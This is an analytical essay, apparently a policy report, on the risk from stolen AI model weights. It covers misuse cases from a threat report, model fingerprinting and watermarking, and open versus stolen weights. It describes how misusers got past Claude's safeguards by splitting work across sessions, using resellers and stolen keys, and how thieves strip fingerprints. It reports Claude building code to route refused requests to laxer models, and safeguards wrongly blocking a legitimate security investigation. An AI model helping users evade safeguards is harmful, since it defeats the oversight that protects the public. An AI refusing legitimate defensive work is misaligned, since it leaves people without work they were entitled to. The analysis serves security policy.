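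Anthropic banned the accounts, helped to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days. The platform then began sending biology questions to competitors' models that refused less, and its developers wrote a test to check that questions Claude would refuse never reached it. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers had described the work as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped to edit its write-ups. The classifier had stopped the dangerous requests on Claude, but the ban did not end the research or the platform. Governments still benefited from learning that the research existed and had gone beyond a funding proposal.

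A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. From the sessions, investigators pieced together three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They also learned of a failed field test, because the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong within hours of firing a guided rocket. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

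The ban had even less effect in Mali. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and it can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the software, but the finished system could keep running as before because it uses local AI models on local computers.

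Anthropic cannot see which phone numbers the Malian agency looks up, much as it could not see what a thief does with a stolen model. It knows about the agency's system only because the consultant built it with Claude. If the consultant had used a private copy of Claude, Anthropic would probably have learned nothing about the system.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The paper sorts the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

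Many of these users were preparing for attacks. The study found that 574 of them, or 69%, had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. A developer can therefore see many attacks being prepared before the victim's systems could show any sign of them. If the model were stolen, the developer would see none of that preparation.

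Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added the points for each part instead of multiplying them so that someone with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise.

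One espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. The group stood out because it let Claude chain the steps together and choose what to do next. Anthropic could see this in the transcripts, but a victim would mostly have seen a series of familiar techniques.

The study cannot be used to estimate how much misuse Anthropic misses, because the researchers chose only among detected accounts, picking those for which they had enough detail. Two influence operations in the threat report suggest that Anthropic does miss some. It found one after a tip from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner and the other after a tip from OpenAI, so its own systems had presumably missed both.

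In these accounts, too, a developer is describing its own work. Anthropic argues that its strongest biology abilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users, and it runs such a programme. Outsiders can check some of the cases. For example, Microsoft described one of the Russian group's methods, an attack on hotel guests' wifi, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. The biology cases are much harder to check. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions, countries and specific agents, partly because it was unsure what the researchers intended.

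### Evidence outside the developer's systems

Without the developer's records, investigators would have to rely on other evidence. They might want to know who attacked, whether the attackers used AI, and whether they used the stolen model. Answering one of these questions may not help much to answer the others.

Investigators can often identify an attacker without knowing anything about the model or having data from the developer's servers. Hackers leave malware, server addresses and login records on their victims' systems, and they make mistakes. Anthropic describes a ShinyHunters affiliate who exposed the address of one of their own servers and several access tokens. Cloud companies have billing records, and suppliers have records of orders. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to help disguise who was buying German magnetometers, but still had to ask suppliers for quotations and give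 a delivery address in Russia. Governments and United Nations panels have long traced weapons programmes through recovered hardware and public sources, and intelligence services have informants and intercepted messages.

AI can make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a clue that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable, citing a lone French-speaking hacktivist who got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. The Russian espionage group had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it, which probably makes its attacks harder to link to one another.

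It is harder to tell from the victim's side whether the attackers used AI. Speed is one clue. One ShinyHunters attack went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But ordinary scripts are fast too, and Anthropic says none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. In biology there may be no clue, since examining a virus would not reveal who advised the people who made it.

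Even clear evidence that an attacker used AI would leave many possible models. A service's name is poor evidence of which model it runs. One criminal group sold cheap access to another model under the name "Claude". According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. An attack beyond the abilities of any public model might point to a stolen one, but only if investigators could also rule out a very skilled human team.

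Police can often arrest an attacker without knowing which model they used. The developer and its government have a stronger reason to find out, because evidence that someone is using a stolen model may be the first sign of the theft.

### Recognising the model

Researchers have developed ways to identify a model from its weights, its replies to particular questions, or the ordinary text it writes. A fingerprint is a feature that distinguishes one model from others. *ForgetMark* (2026) divides fingerprints into intrinsic ones, which the model already has, and implanted ones, which the developer adds by training the model to give a specific response to a secret trigger.

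Some intrinsic fingerprints are calculated from the weights themselves. *SELF* (2025) tested one on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and could still recognise the model after fine-tuning heavy enough to make it perform much worse. A match would be strong evidence, but investigators can check for one only if they have the suspect's weights, such as after police seize a thief's computer or the thief publishes the file. In 2024, for example, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b online. It was a company's internal model, which the company had shared privately for early access, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*.

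To check for a hidden trigger, the developer only needs to send the secret questions to a suspicious service. If an unrelated model had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving each expected reply, and those chances were independent, it would match three triggers only once in a billion tests. Even a perfect match would not prove theft, because the service might be secretly passing questions to the developer's real model, as Moonshot did. The developer could check this by looking for the trigger questions in its own traffic. The developer cannot run the test if the thief lets nobody else query the model.

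Published results on whether triggers survive fine-tuning are mixed. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased one earlier trigger scheme and made another unreliable, while its own scheme held up better. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their implanted fingerprints through further training, and the fingerprints also survived compression. Both favorable results come from the papers that proposed the methods, and ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test compared with what a thief could do to avoid recognition.

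Nasery and colleagues ran the harsher test, assuming that the thief has the weights and knows how the identification scheme works, but not its secrets. Their attacks defeated eight of ten recent schemes completely and the other two in 94% and 65% of attempts, while the models remained useful. The models had only about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for a frontier model. The results still suggest that a developer cannot rely on a trigger to work against a competent thief who sells access to a stolen model.

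Removing refusals can also make a stolen model harder to identify. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by patterns of internal activity linked to refusal. The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, compression and merging with other models, but it was vulnerable to changes that break the model's safety training. Someone who steals a model to misuse it would probably make those changes.

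### Tracing text to the model

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that a reader won't notice but a detector can find. It is the only one of these techniques that could identify a model from text left behind in an attack. A common kind slightly raises the model's scores for a secretly chosen set of possible next tokens, so that they appear more often. The software that runs the model usually makes this adjustment, so a thief can leave it out.

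Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, instead put the watermark in the model's last layer of weights. If $h$ is the model's internal state and $U$ is the last layer, the scores are normally $Uh$. OpenStamp replaces $U$ with $U + \Delta W$, which makes the scores

$$(U + \Delta W)h = Uh + \Delta W h.$$

The extra term $\Delta W h$ favours certain tokens depending on the context. The developer keeps the original $U$ secret. To test a text of $T$ tokens, the developer calculates how much likelier the marked model was to write it than the original:

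$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

A high score suggests that the text came from the marked model. In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, the detector caught almost every 200-token news passage while wrongly flagging one human-written passage in 100. Compressing the models made almost no difference. After another AI model paraphrased the text, detection fell to 91% for one model and 79% for the other, at the same rate of false alarms.

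Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked models on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows how often detectors then caught text from Llama 2 7B, again with one false alarm in 100.

| Watermark | Detected in news text | Detected in answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Distilled KGW | 95% | 9% |

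The lower figures matter more here, because a thief would mostly use the model to answer instructions. Earlier work found the same weakness. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) concluded that watermarks for open models were not durable, although they survived compression. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) made a watermark more durable when someone merges the marked model with another, but fine-tuning still weakened it.

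Even a fairly good detector would flag mostly innocent texts if few of the texts tested came from the stolen model. Suppose investigators test 10,000 suspicious texts, ten of which came from the stolen model. A detector that catches 70% of marked text would find seven of the ten, but with one false alarm per 100 innocent texts, it would also flag about 100 of those. Bakshi and colleagues add that their score is not a formal statistical test, because its typical value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. The detector would therefore be more useful for producing leads than for proving a case in court.

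If the developer uses the same marked weights for its public service, text the model generates for ordinary customers will carry the watermark too. The developer could search its stored conversations for the suspicious text, and if it found no match, theft would be a more likely explanation. But that search would miss text generated through a zero-data-retention service.

Many attacks also leave too little text to test. A company might recover the wording of a scam email, but a network intrusion may leave only short commands and compiled programs, and a pathogen contains none of the model's text.

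### Whether monitoring is too weak to miss

A sceptic could say that weight theft changes little, because misusers already hide from developers easily. The threat report has plenty of evidence that they do. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks.

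Resellers make it even harder to identify who is using a model. Anthropic found one account that relayed messages for more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The classifier allowed the request because the project focused on weakening a virus. Even if an investigator had found the conversation the next day, the customer would already have had the document.

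Splitting up the work also helps hide it. An Iranian group that developed malware used free Claude accounts spread across 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into smaller sessions. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

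Despite this concealment, Anthropic has still been able to learn what some users are working on. Its investigators searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme inadvertently revealed that there was something to conceal by asking Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

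A long project gives investigators many chances. As an invented example, suppose they have a 10% chance of discovering a project in any given month, independently of other months. The chance that they discover it within a year is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%.$$

The same monitoring would almost never catch an hour-long task in time to stop it. If the project ran on a stolen copy, the developer would have almost no chance of discovering it this way, however long it lasted. The sceptic is therefore mostly right about bans and short tasks, but underestimates how much a developer can learn about a months-long project that doesn't run on a stolen copy.

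### Prevention, warning and deterrence

A ban prevents misuse only until the user regains access, which the chikungunya platform did in a few days. Developers often prevent more misuse by pushing users towards weaker models. A researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model. Someone running stolen weights with the refusals removed can use the stronger model for all of this work.

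Warnings can be useful even when bans fail. Governments that know about a missile programme can watch its suppliers, and a company that knows hackers have its passwords can change them. Weight theft would mostly delay warnings of hacking until somebody found traces on a victim's system, by which time the attackers might have copied the data. The delay could be much worse for biological attacks. Anthropic points out that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. If intelligence services and suppliers had missed the project, the first sign might be sick people, and even then, people might not suspect an attack.

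Guru and colleagues used what they found in the banned accounts to improve Anthropic's detectors, which protects against later users who try the same thing. After a theft, the developer could learn from misuse on a private copy only if somebody else discovered it and passed on the details.

Deterrence is harder to measure because nobody counts the people who decide not to try. The fake identities and vague descriptions in the threat report suggest that many users worry about discovery, though some may only want to keep their accounts. A state-backed laboratory has little to fear from a foreign company's ban. Someone whose local police would act on a developer's report has much more to fear and so would gain more from a private copy, but would still risk arrest for the attack itself.

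Triggers and watermarks may also deter a thief who sells access to the model, even if they often fail, because the thief cannot be sure of having found them all. They are much less of a threat to a thief who keeps the model private and publishes none of its output.

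## Stolen weights compared with openly released weights

Anyone can legally download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it where the developer can't see, so a misuser who wants a private model doesn't have to steal one. The added risk from theft therefore also depends on what a stolen model can do that an open one can't. The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, and that gap can matter a lot for hacking. However, a stolen model may stay within one organisation, whereas an open release is available to everyone who might misuse it.

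### What the two have in common

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart from closed ones. More people can get the model, they can customise it more, and they can run and adapt it on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw it, and cannot monitor or moderate its use. A stolen model has all of these except the first, and gains that too if the thief publishes it.

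Legal restrictions do little to prevent misuse of either stolen or openly released weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence banned military use of its open models and that the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

A thief can also keep a model private for years and then publish it. After that, nobody can make it private again, as Tse and colleagues point out about open releases.

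### How they differ

| | Open release | Stolen copy that the thief keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Anyone with an internet connection | One group, probably a skilled one |
| Need for secrecy | None | Strong, since discovery could cost the thief a great deal |
| Tools and altered versions | Strangers fix bugs and publish versions without refusals | The thief has to do the work alone |
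| Testing beforehand | The developer can test altered versions and decide not to release | The thief takes whatever is on the server |
| Benefits to defenders | Defenders can use the model too | None |
| Public awareness | Everyone knows that the model is available | Perhaps only the thief knows |
| Capability | Usually months behind the best closed models | Possibly the best model, or one not yet released |

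Shared tools help people with little skill the most. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" finds about 7,000 models. CBS News later reported more than 8,000 under "abliterated" alone. Many of these are probably the same model in different sizes, but a novice needs only one that works, whereas with a stolen model the novice would need the thief's help.

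Some developers of open models test what altered versions might do before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. It removed hacking-related material from the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. If Moonshot kept the version that scored 90.5%, someone who broke into its systems could steal it.

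Other open models get less scrutiny. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. In August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary review of new frontier models, but American open-weight models were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A stolen closed model may therefore have had more testing than an open one. However, that testing helps less after a theft if the developer relied on filters and monitoring when deciding to release the model, because the stolen weights don't include them.

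Defenders can prepare for an open release because they know about it. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights, so companies could learn roughly what attackers were about to get. If a theft went undetected, defenders would keep preparing only for the models they knew attackers had.

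### Whether open models help defenders

Companies and researchers disagree about how much open models help defenders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's debut prompted Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open weights. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers lose control of open models and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Microsoft's copy (2026) adds that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect."

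Hugging Face's experience is a good example for the letter's side. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos replies in the same article that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

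Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a post on the company's website. He opposed a ban on open weights, but thought broad access at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

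Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei's argument seems stronger for biology, where defences have to be manufactured and then delivered through clinics. The letter's argument seems stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it. But even someone who accepts the whole letter has reason to worry about theft, because defenders can't use a stolen copy that is kept secret. Closed models can be breached, as the letter states, but that is as much a reason for better security as for openness.

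### How far open models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if the open model had been required to score strictly higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

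Epoch says it may have underestimated the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. However, private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make the gap look bigger. The newsletter Interconnects also criticizes Epoch's index for relying on simple test set-ups that lack the programming tools models train with.

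AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, but in attacks on simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October. AISI warns against applying its result to fields other than hacking, so these figures are little help in estimating the lag for biological weapons.

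These lags are measured between released models, but a thief might get a model before its release. Suppose a developer tests a model privately for two months, and open models take another six months after its release to match it. Someone who steals the model at the start of testing has an eight-month lead over people who rely on open models. Because the stolen copy stays the same, this lead shrinks as open models improve.

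### Why months do not measure harm

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research of 291 hacking tasks. It measured the length of task that models could manage, in human working time, and found that this had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the trend is steady, a lag of $L$ months means that the best closed models can manage tasks longer by a factor of

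$$r = 2^{L/5.7}.$$

A four-month lag gives a factor of 1.6, and a seven-month lag gives 2.3.

The same factor can mean a great deal of extra harm or none, depending on how long an attack takes. If an open model can manage tasks of up to three hours and a stolen one up to six, the stolen model adds little to a two-hour attack. It may succeed at a five-hour attack where the open model would fail. Neither model is enough by itself for a 40-hour attack.

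Open models are already good enough for some serious attacks. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who wants to attack users before they receive a fix has little reason to steal a better model.

A stolen model could help more with longer attacks. An attack on one of AISI's simulated networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A real attacker who got only that far might gain nothing, so a model that could finish the remaining steps would help much more than its lead in months suggests.

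Progress is also uneven. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that its lag figures do not predict whether open models will match them. Kimi K3 approached the American frontier in general ability but did much worse in the July assessment of its hacking skills. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The assessment tested, among other things, whether a model can build a complete attack from a known flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American institute, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably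 the best open model at its release.

Attackers who use an open model can make up some of its lag by letting it work longer. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, a bigger improvement than the trend would bring in seven months. Open models may not gain as much from extra tokens, but they are cheap to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a stolen model can buy more tokens too, so extra spending narrows the gap mainly for attacks that the open model can eventually finish.

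### Three leaks that became public releases

In October 2022, an intruder broke into code repositories belonging to NovelAI, an American company that had launched an anime image generator days earlier. The generator's weights soon spread by BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Within days, the maintainer of a popular free program added features that the leaked model needed. Hobbyists then blended the leaked weights into new models, and many people who used those models had probably never heard of the theft.

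The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked without a break-in. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. In July, Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2.

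An anonymous user posted Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, in January 2024. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was an older model that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked. The file was a compressed version of the model, but hobbyists soon converted it into a format they could alter and made new models from it.

The documented harm from these leaks is slight. NovelAI lost control of its main product, but it had built its model on Stable Diffusion, which was already open, so anyone who wanted abusive images had a close substitute. After the LLaMA leak, two American senators warned Meta about fraud, malware and harassment, but they mostly described possible misuse. There seems to be no public record of a serious attack using Miqu. None of the three models could have helped much with a sophisticated attack, so we can infer little from these leaks about what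 would happen if a model like Mythos leaked.

The leaks show that a private model can quickly become public, and that an insider can release it as easily as a hacker can. But they are a biased sample, since people know about them only because somebody published the weights. They don't show that a spy agency would publish a model it had stolen.

### What people have done with open models

The clearest documented misuse of open models is the creation of child sexual abuse images. Casper quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material, as finding that perpetrators prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, with little chance of moderation or detection. Stolen copies of frontier language models would add little to this problem, since free image models can already produce these images.

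There is much less evidence about mass-casualty attacks. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. More recently, CBS News reported on a demonstration in which the security firm Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6 and the model produced instructions for making bombs and sarin. This is evidence that the model will provide such instructions, but not that they work or that anyone has followed them.

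The record probably understates the misuse of open models, since nobody tracks it as Anthropic does for Claude. Still, a large attack would be hard to hide, even if the attacker could hide which model was used. The lack of a known catastrophe is fair evidence that the open models of the past few years did not make one easy. It is much weaker evidence about current ones, which people have had for only months.

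### Worst case or lesser danger

Theft is arguably the worst case of an open release. The thief may choose a model that no responsible developer would publish, perhaps a helpful-only version, and defenders get neither a copy nor a warning. The model may also spread later, since a developer can't rely on an unidentified thief to keep it private. Someone in the thief's organisation could leak it, as an employee of a Mistral customer did with one of Mistral's models, or another hacker could steal it from the thief.

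Stolen weights may be dangerous even if the thief keeps them completely secret. Amodei wrote in his reply to the letter that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and its security ministry. A stolen American model could be used in the same way.

A single thief who keeps a stolen model secret could be far less dangerous than all the people who might download the same model if it were openly released. Very few people want to kill on a large scale, but an open release gives the model to every one of them who can run it. Thieves usually have other motives, and they have to use the model sparingly to avoid revealing the theft.

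That argument is convincing when the two models are the same. It is harder to compare a stolen frontier model with an open one that is six months older. For crimes that the older model can already support, the open release is almost certainly worse, because many more people can use the model to commit them. For a long attack on a well-defended network, the theft may be worse, because it could give a skilled group an ability that no open model offers. Treating theft as equivalent to an open release is sensible when deciding how well to guard the weights, but it would exaggerate the expected harm from a thief who is likely to keep them private.

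### Applying the marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues propose a test for claims that open models increase risk. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, the risk that already exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against any added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies and found that most had not shown how much risk open models added. The evidence was stronger for fake sexual images than for biological weapons.

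Criminals carried out ransomware attacks on hospitals, encrypting patient records and demanding payment, long before they had capable AI models. Hospitals already rely on backups, software updates and the police. Both are true whether a model's weights are stolen or openly released.

Stolen and openly released weights add different risks. An open model such as GLM-5.3 could make attacks cheaper for thousands of criminals, though some of them could already get similar help from jailbroken online services. A stolen frontier model could make one gang much better at attacks that GLM-5.3 can't complete. Hospitals can test their own systems with the open model, but to defend against the stolen one they would depend on software companies with legitimate access to the original or a newer model. Hospitals also might not know that the threat had changed.

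There is less evidence that either stolen or openly released weights add to the risk of biological weapons. The lag figures don't cover biology, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss found only small gains over existing open models. An open release would help novices most, because they are unlikely to steal a frontier model and could use ready-made versions without refusals. Theft would matter most if the thief, or someone the thief gave the model to, already had a laboratory and needed expert help. Defending against a biological weapon would be slow in either case.

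The marginal risk from stolen weights also depends on which models are already public. If an open model as capable as Mythos appeared tomorrow, the marginal risk of stealing Mythos would fall almost to zero, although the world would be no safer. If governments instead persuaded developers to hold back dangerous open models, as Moonshot says it aims to do for hacking, stolen weights would become more valuable to people seeking to misuse them, and the security of closed models would matter more.

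## Who could steal the weights and who would use them for mass harm

The fifth premise is that someone who obtains a stolen model both wants to cause grave harm and can. The usual objection is that the people able to steal a model are not the people who want to use it for mass killing. Stealing well-guarded weights takes skills found mainly in governments. Governments have good reasons not to kill indiscriminately, and a stolen model is most useful to them if nobody else has it. Groups that want mass casualties can rarely break into a frontier developer. If this is true, theft adds little to the risk of a catastrophe, no matter how dangerous the model would be if such groups had it.

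Google DeepMind uses a version of this mismatch argument in its safety framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes DeepMind's claim that the people whom AI would help most with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources. DeepMind thinks they are probably less capable of stealing weights than a criminal syndicate. The argument is fairly convincing for bioterrorism, with some worrying exceptions. It fails for state hacking and surveillance, where the likely thief is also the likely misuser.

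### Five classes of thief

DeepMind took its scale for rating attackers from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) draws on consultations with about 30 experts and sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC). Each class has a matching security level (SL), which a developer reaches when its defences can probably stop attacks of that class.

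| Class | Comparable to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
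| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from a state | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The classes describe single operations, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. RAND put both gangs and insiders in OC3, the most mixed class, because stopping either takes about the same investment, although an insider such as an angry researcher has far less money and expertise than a gang.

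Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and used the experts' opinions to score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Probably only states could use some of these; the report counts eight in one place and about a dozen in another. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, criminal syndicates scored 4 for finding and using a single unknown software flaw but 2 for having a large stock of such flaws, for which states scored 4 or 5. The scores assume a target with only SL1 defences, so they overstate an attacker's chances against a well-defended developer.

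Whether only states can steal the weights depends on how well the developer guards them. At SL2, a criminal syndicate or a well-resourced terrorist organisation might succeed. According to RAND's 2024 report, SL2 is also not designed to stop insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the likely thieves are mostly states, but they may make many attempts. RAND says the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If five of these targeted one developer, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%.

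In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The experts disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do. That helps the mismatch argument, which requires only that weak attackers fail, even if states succeed.

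### How far fear restrains states

A state that released a pathogen would risk retaliation, and a contagious disease could spread to its own people. These are good reasons for restraint, but they are weaker when the victims can't easily retaliate. The Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War. Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. In 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in an attack that Western governments blame on the Syrian government. In all three cases the victims had little means of retaliating in kind. The record supports a narrower claim than the mismatch argument makes, namely that states seldom use such weapons against countries that can hit back.

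A state may also want a stolen model to help build a weapon it has no plan to use. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. A similar programme today could get expert help from a stolen model without exposing its work to the developer's investigators, unlike the chikungunya researchers, who exposed theirs. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. The state would be both the thief and the misuser, at least in building the weapon, but people would die only if it later attacked or had an accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people.

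Fear of retaliation has done much less to prevent hacking. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on computers far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017. RAND cites estimates of more than $10 billion in damage. Hacking is easier to deny than a missile strike, and its victims usually respond with sanctions or criminal charges, which some governments are willing to accept.

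Governments have an interest in keeping a stolen model secret, but they may fail to do so. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. The following month, one of those tools helped the WannaCry ransomware spread to 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The American and British governments blame North Korea for the attack.

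### What mass-casualty attackers have managed

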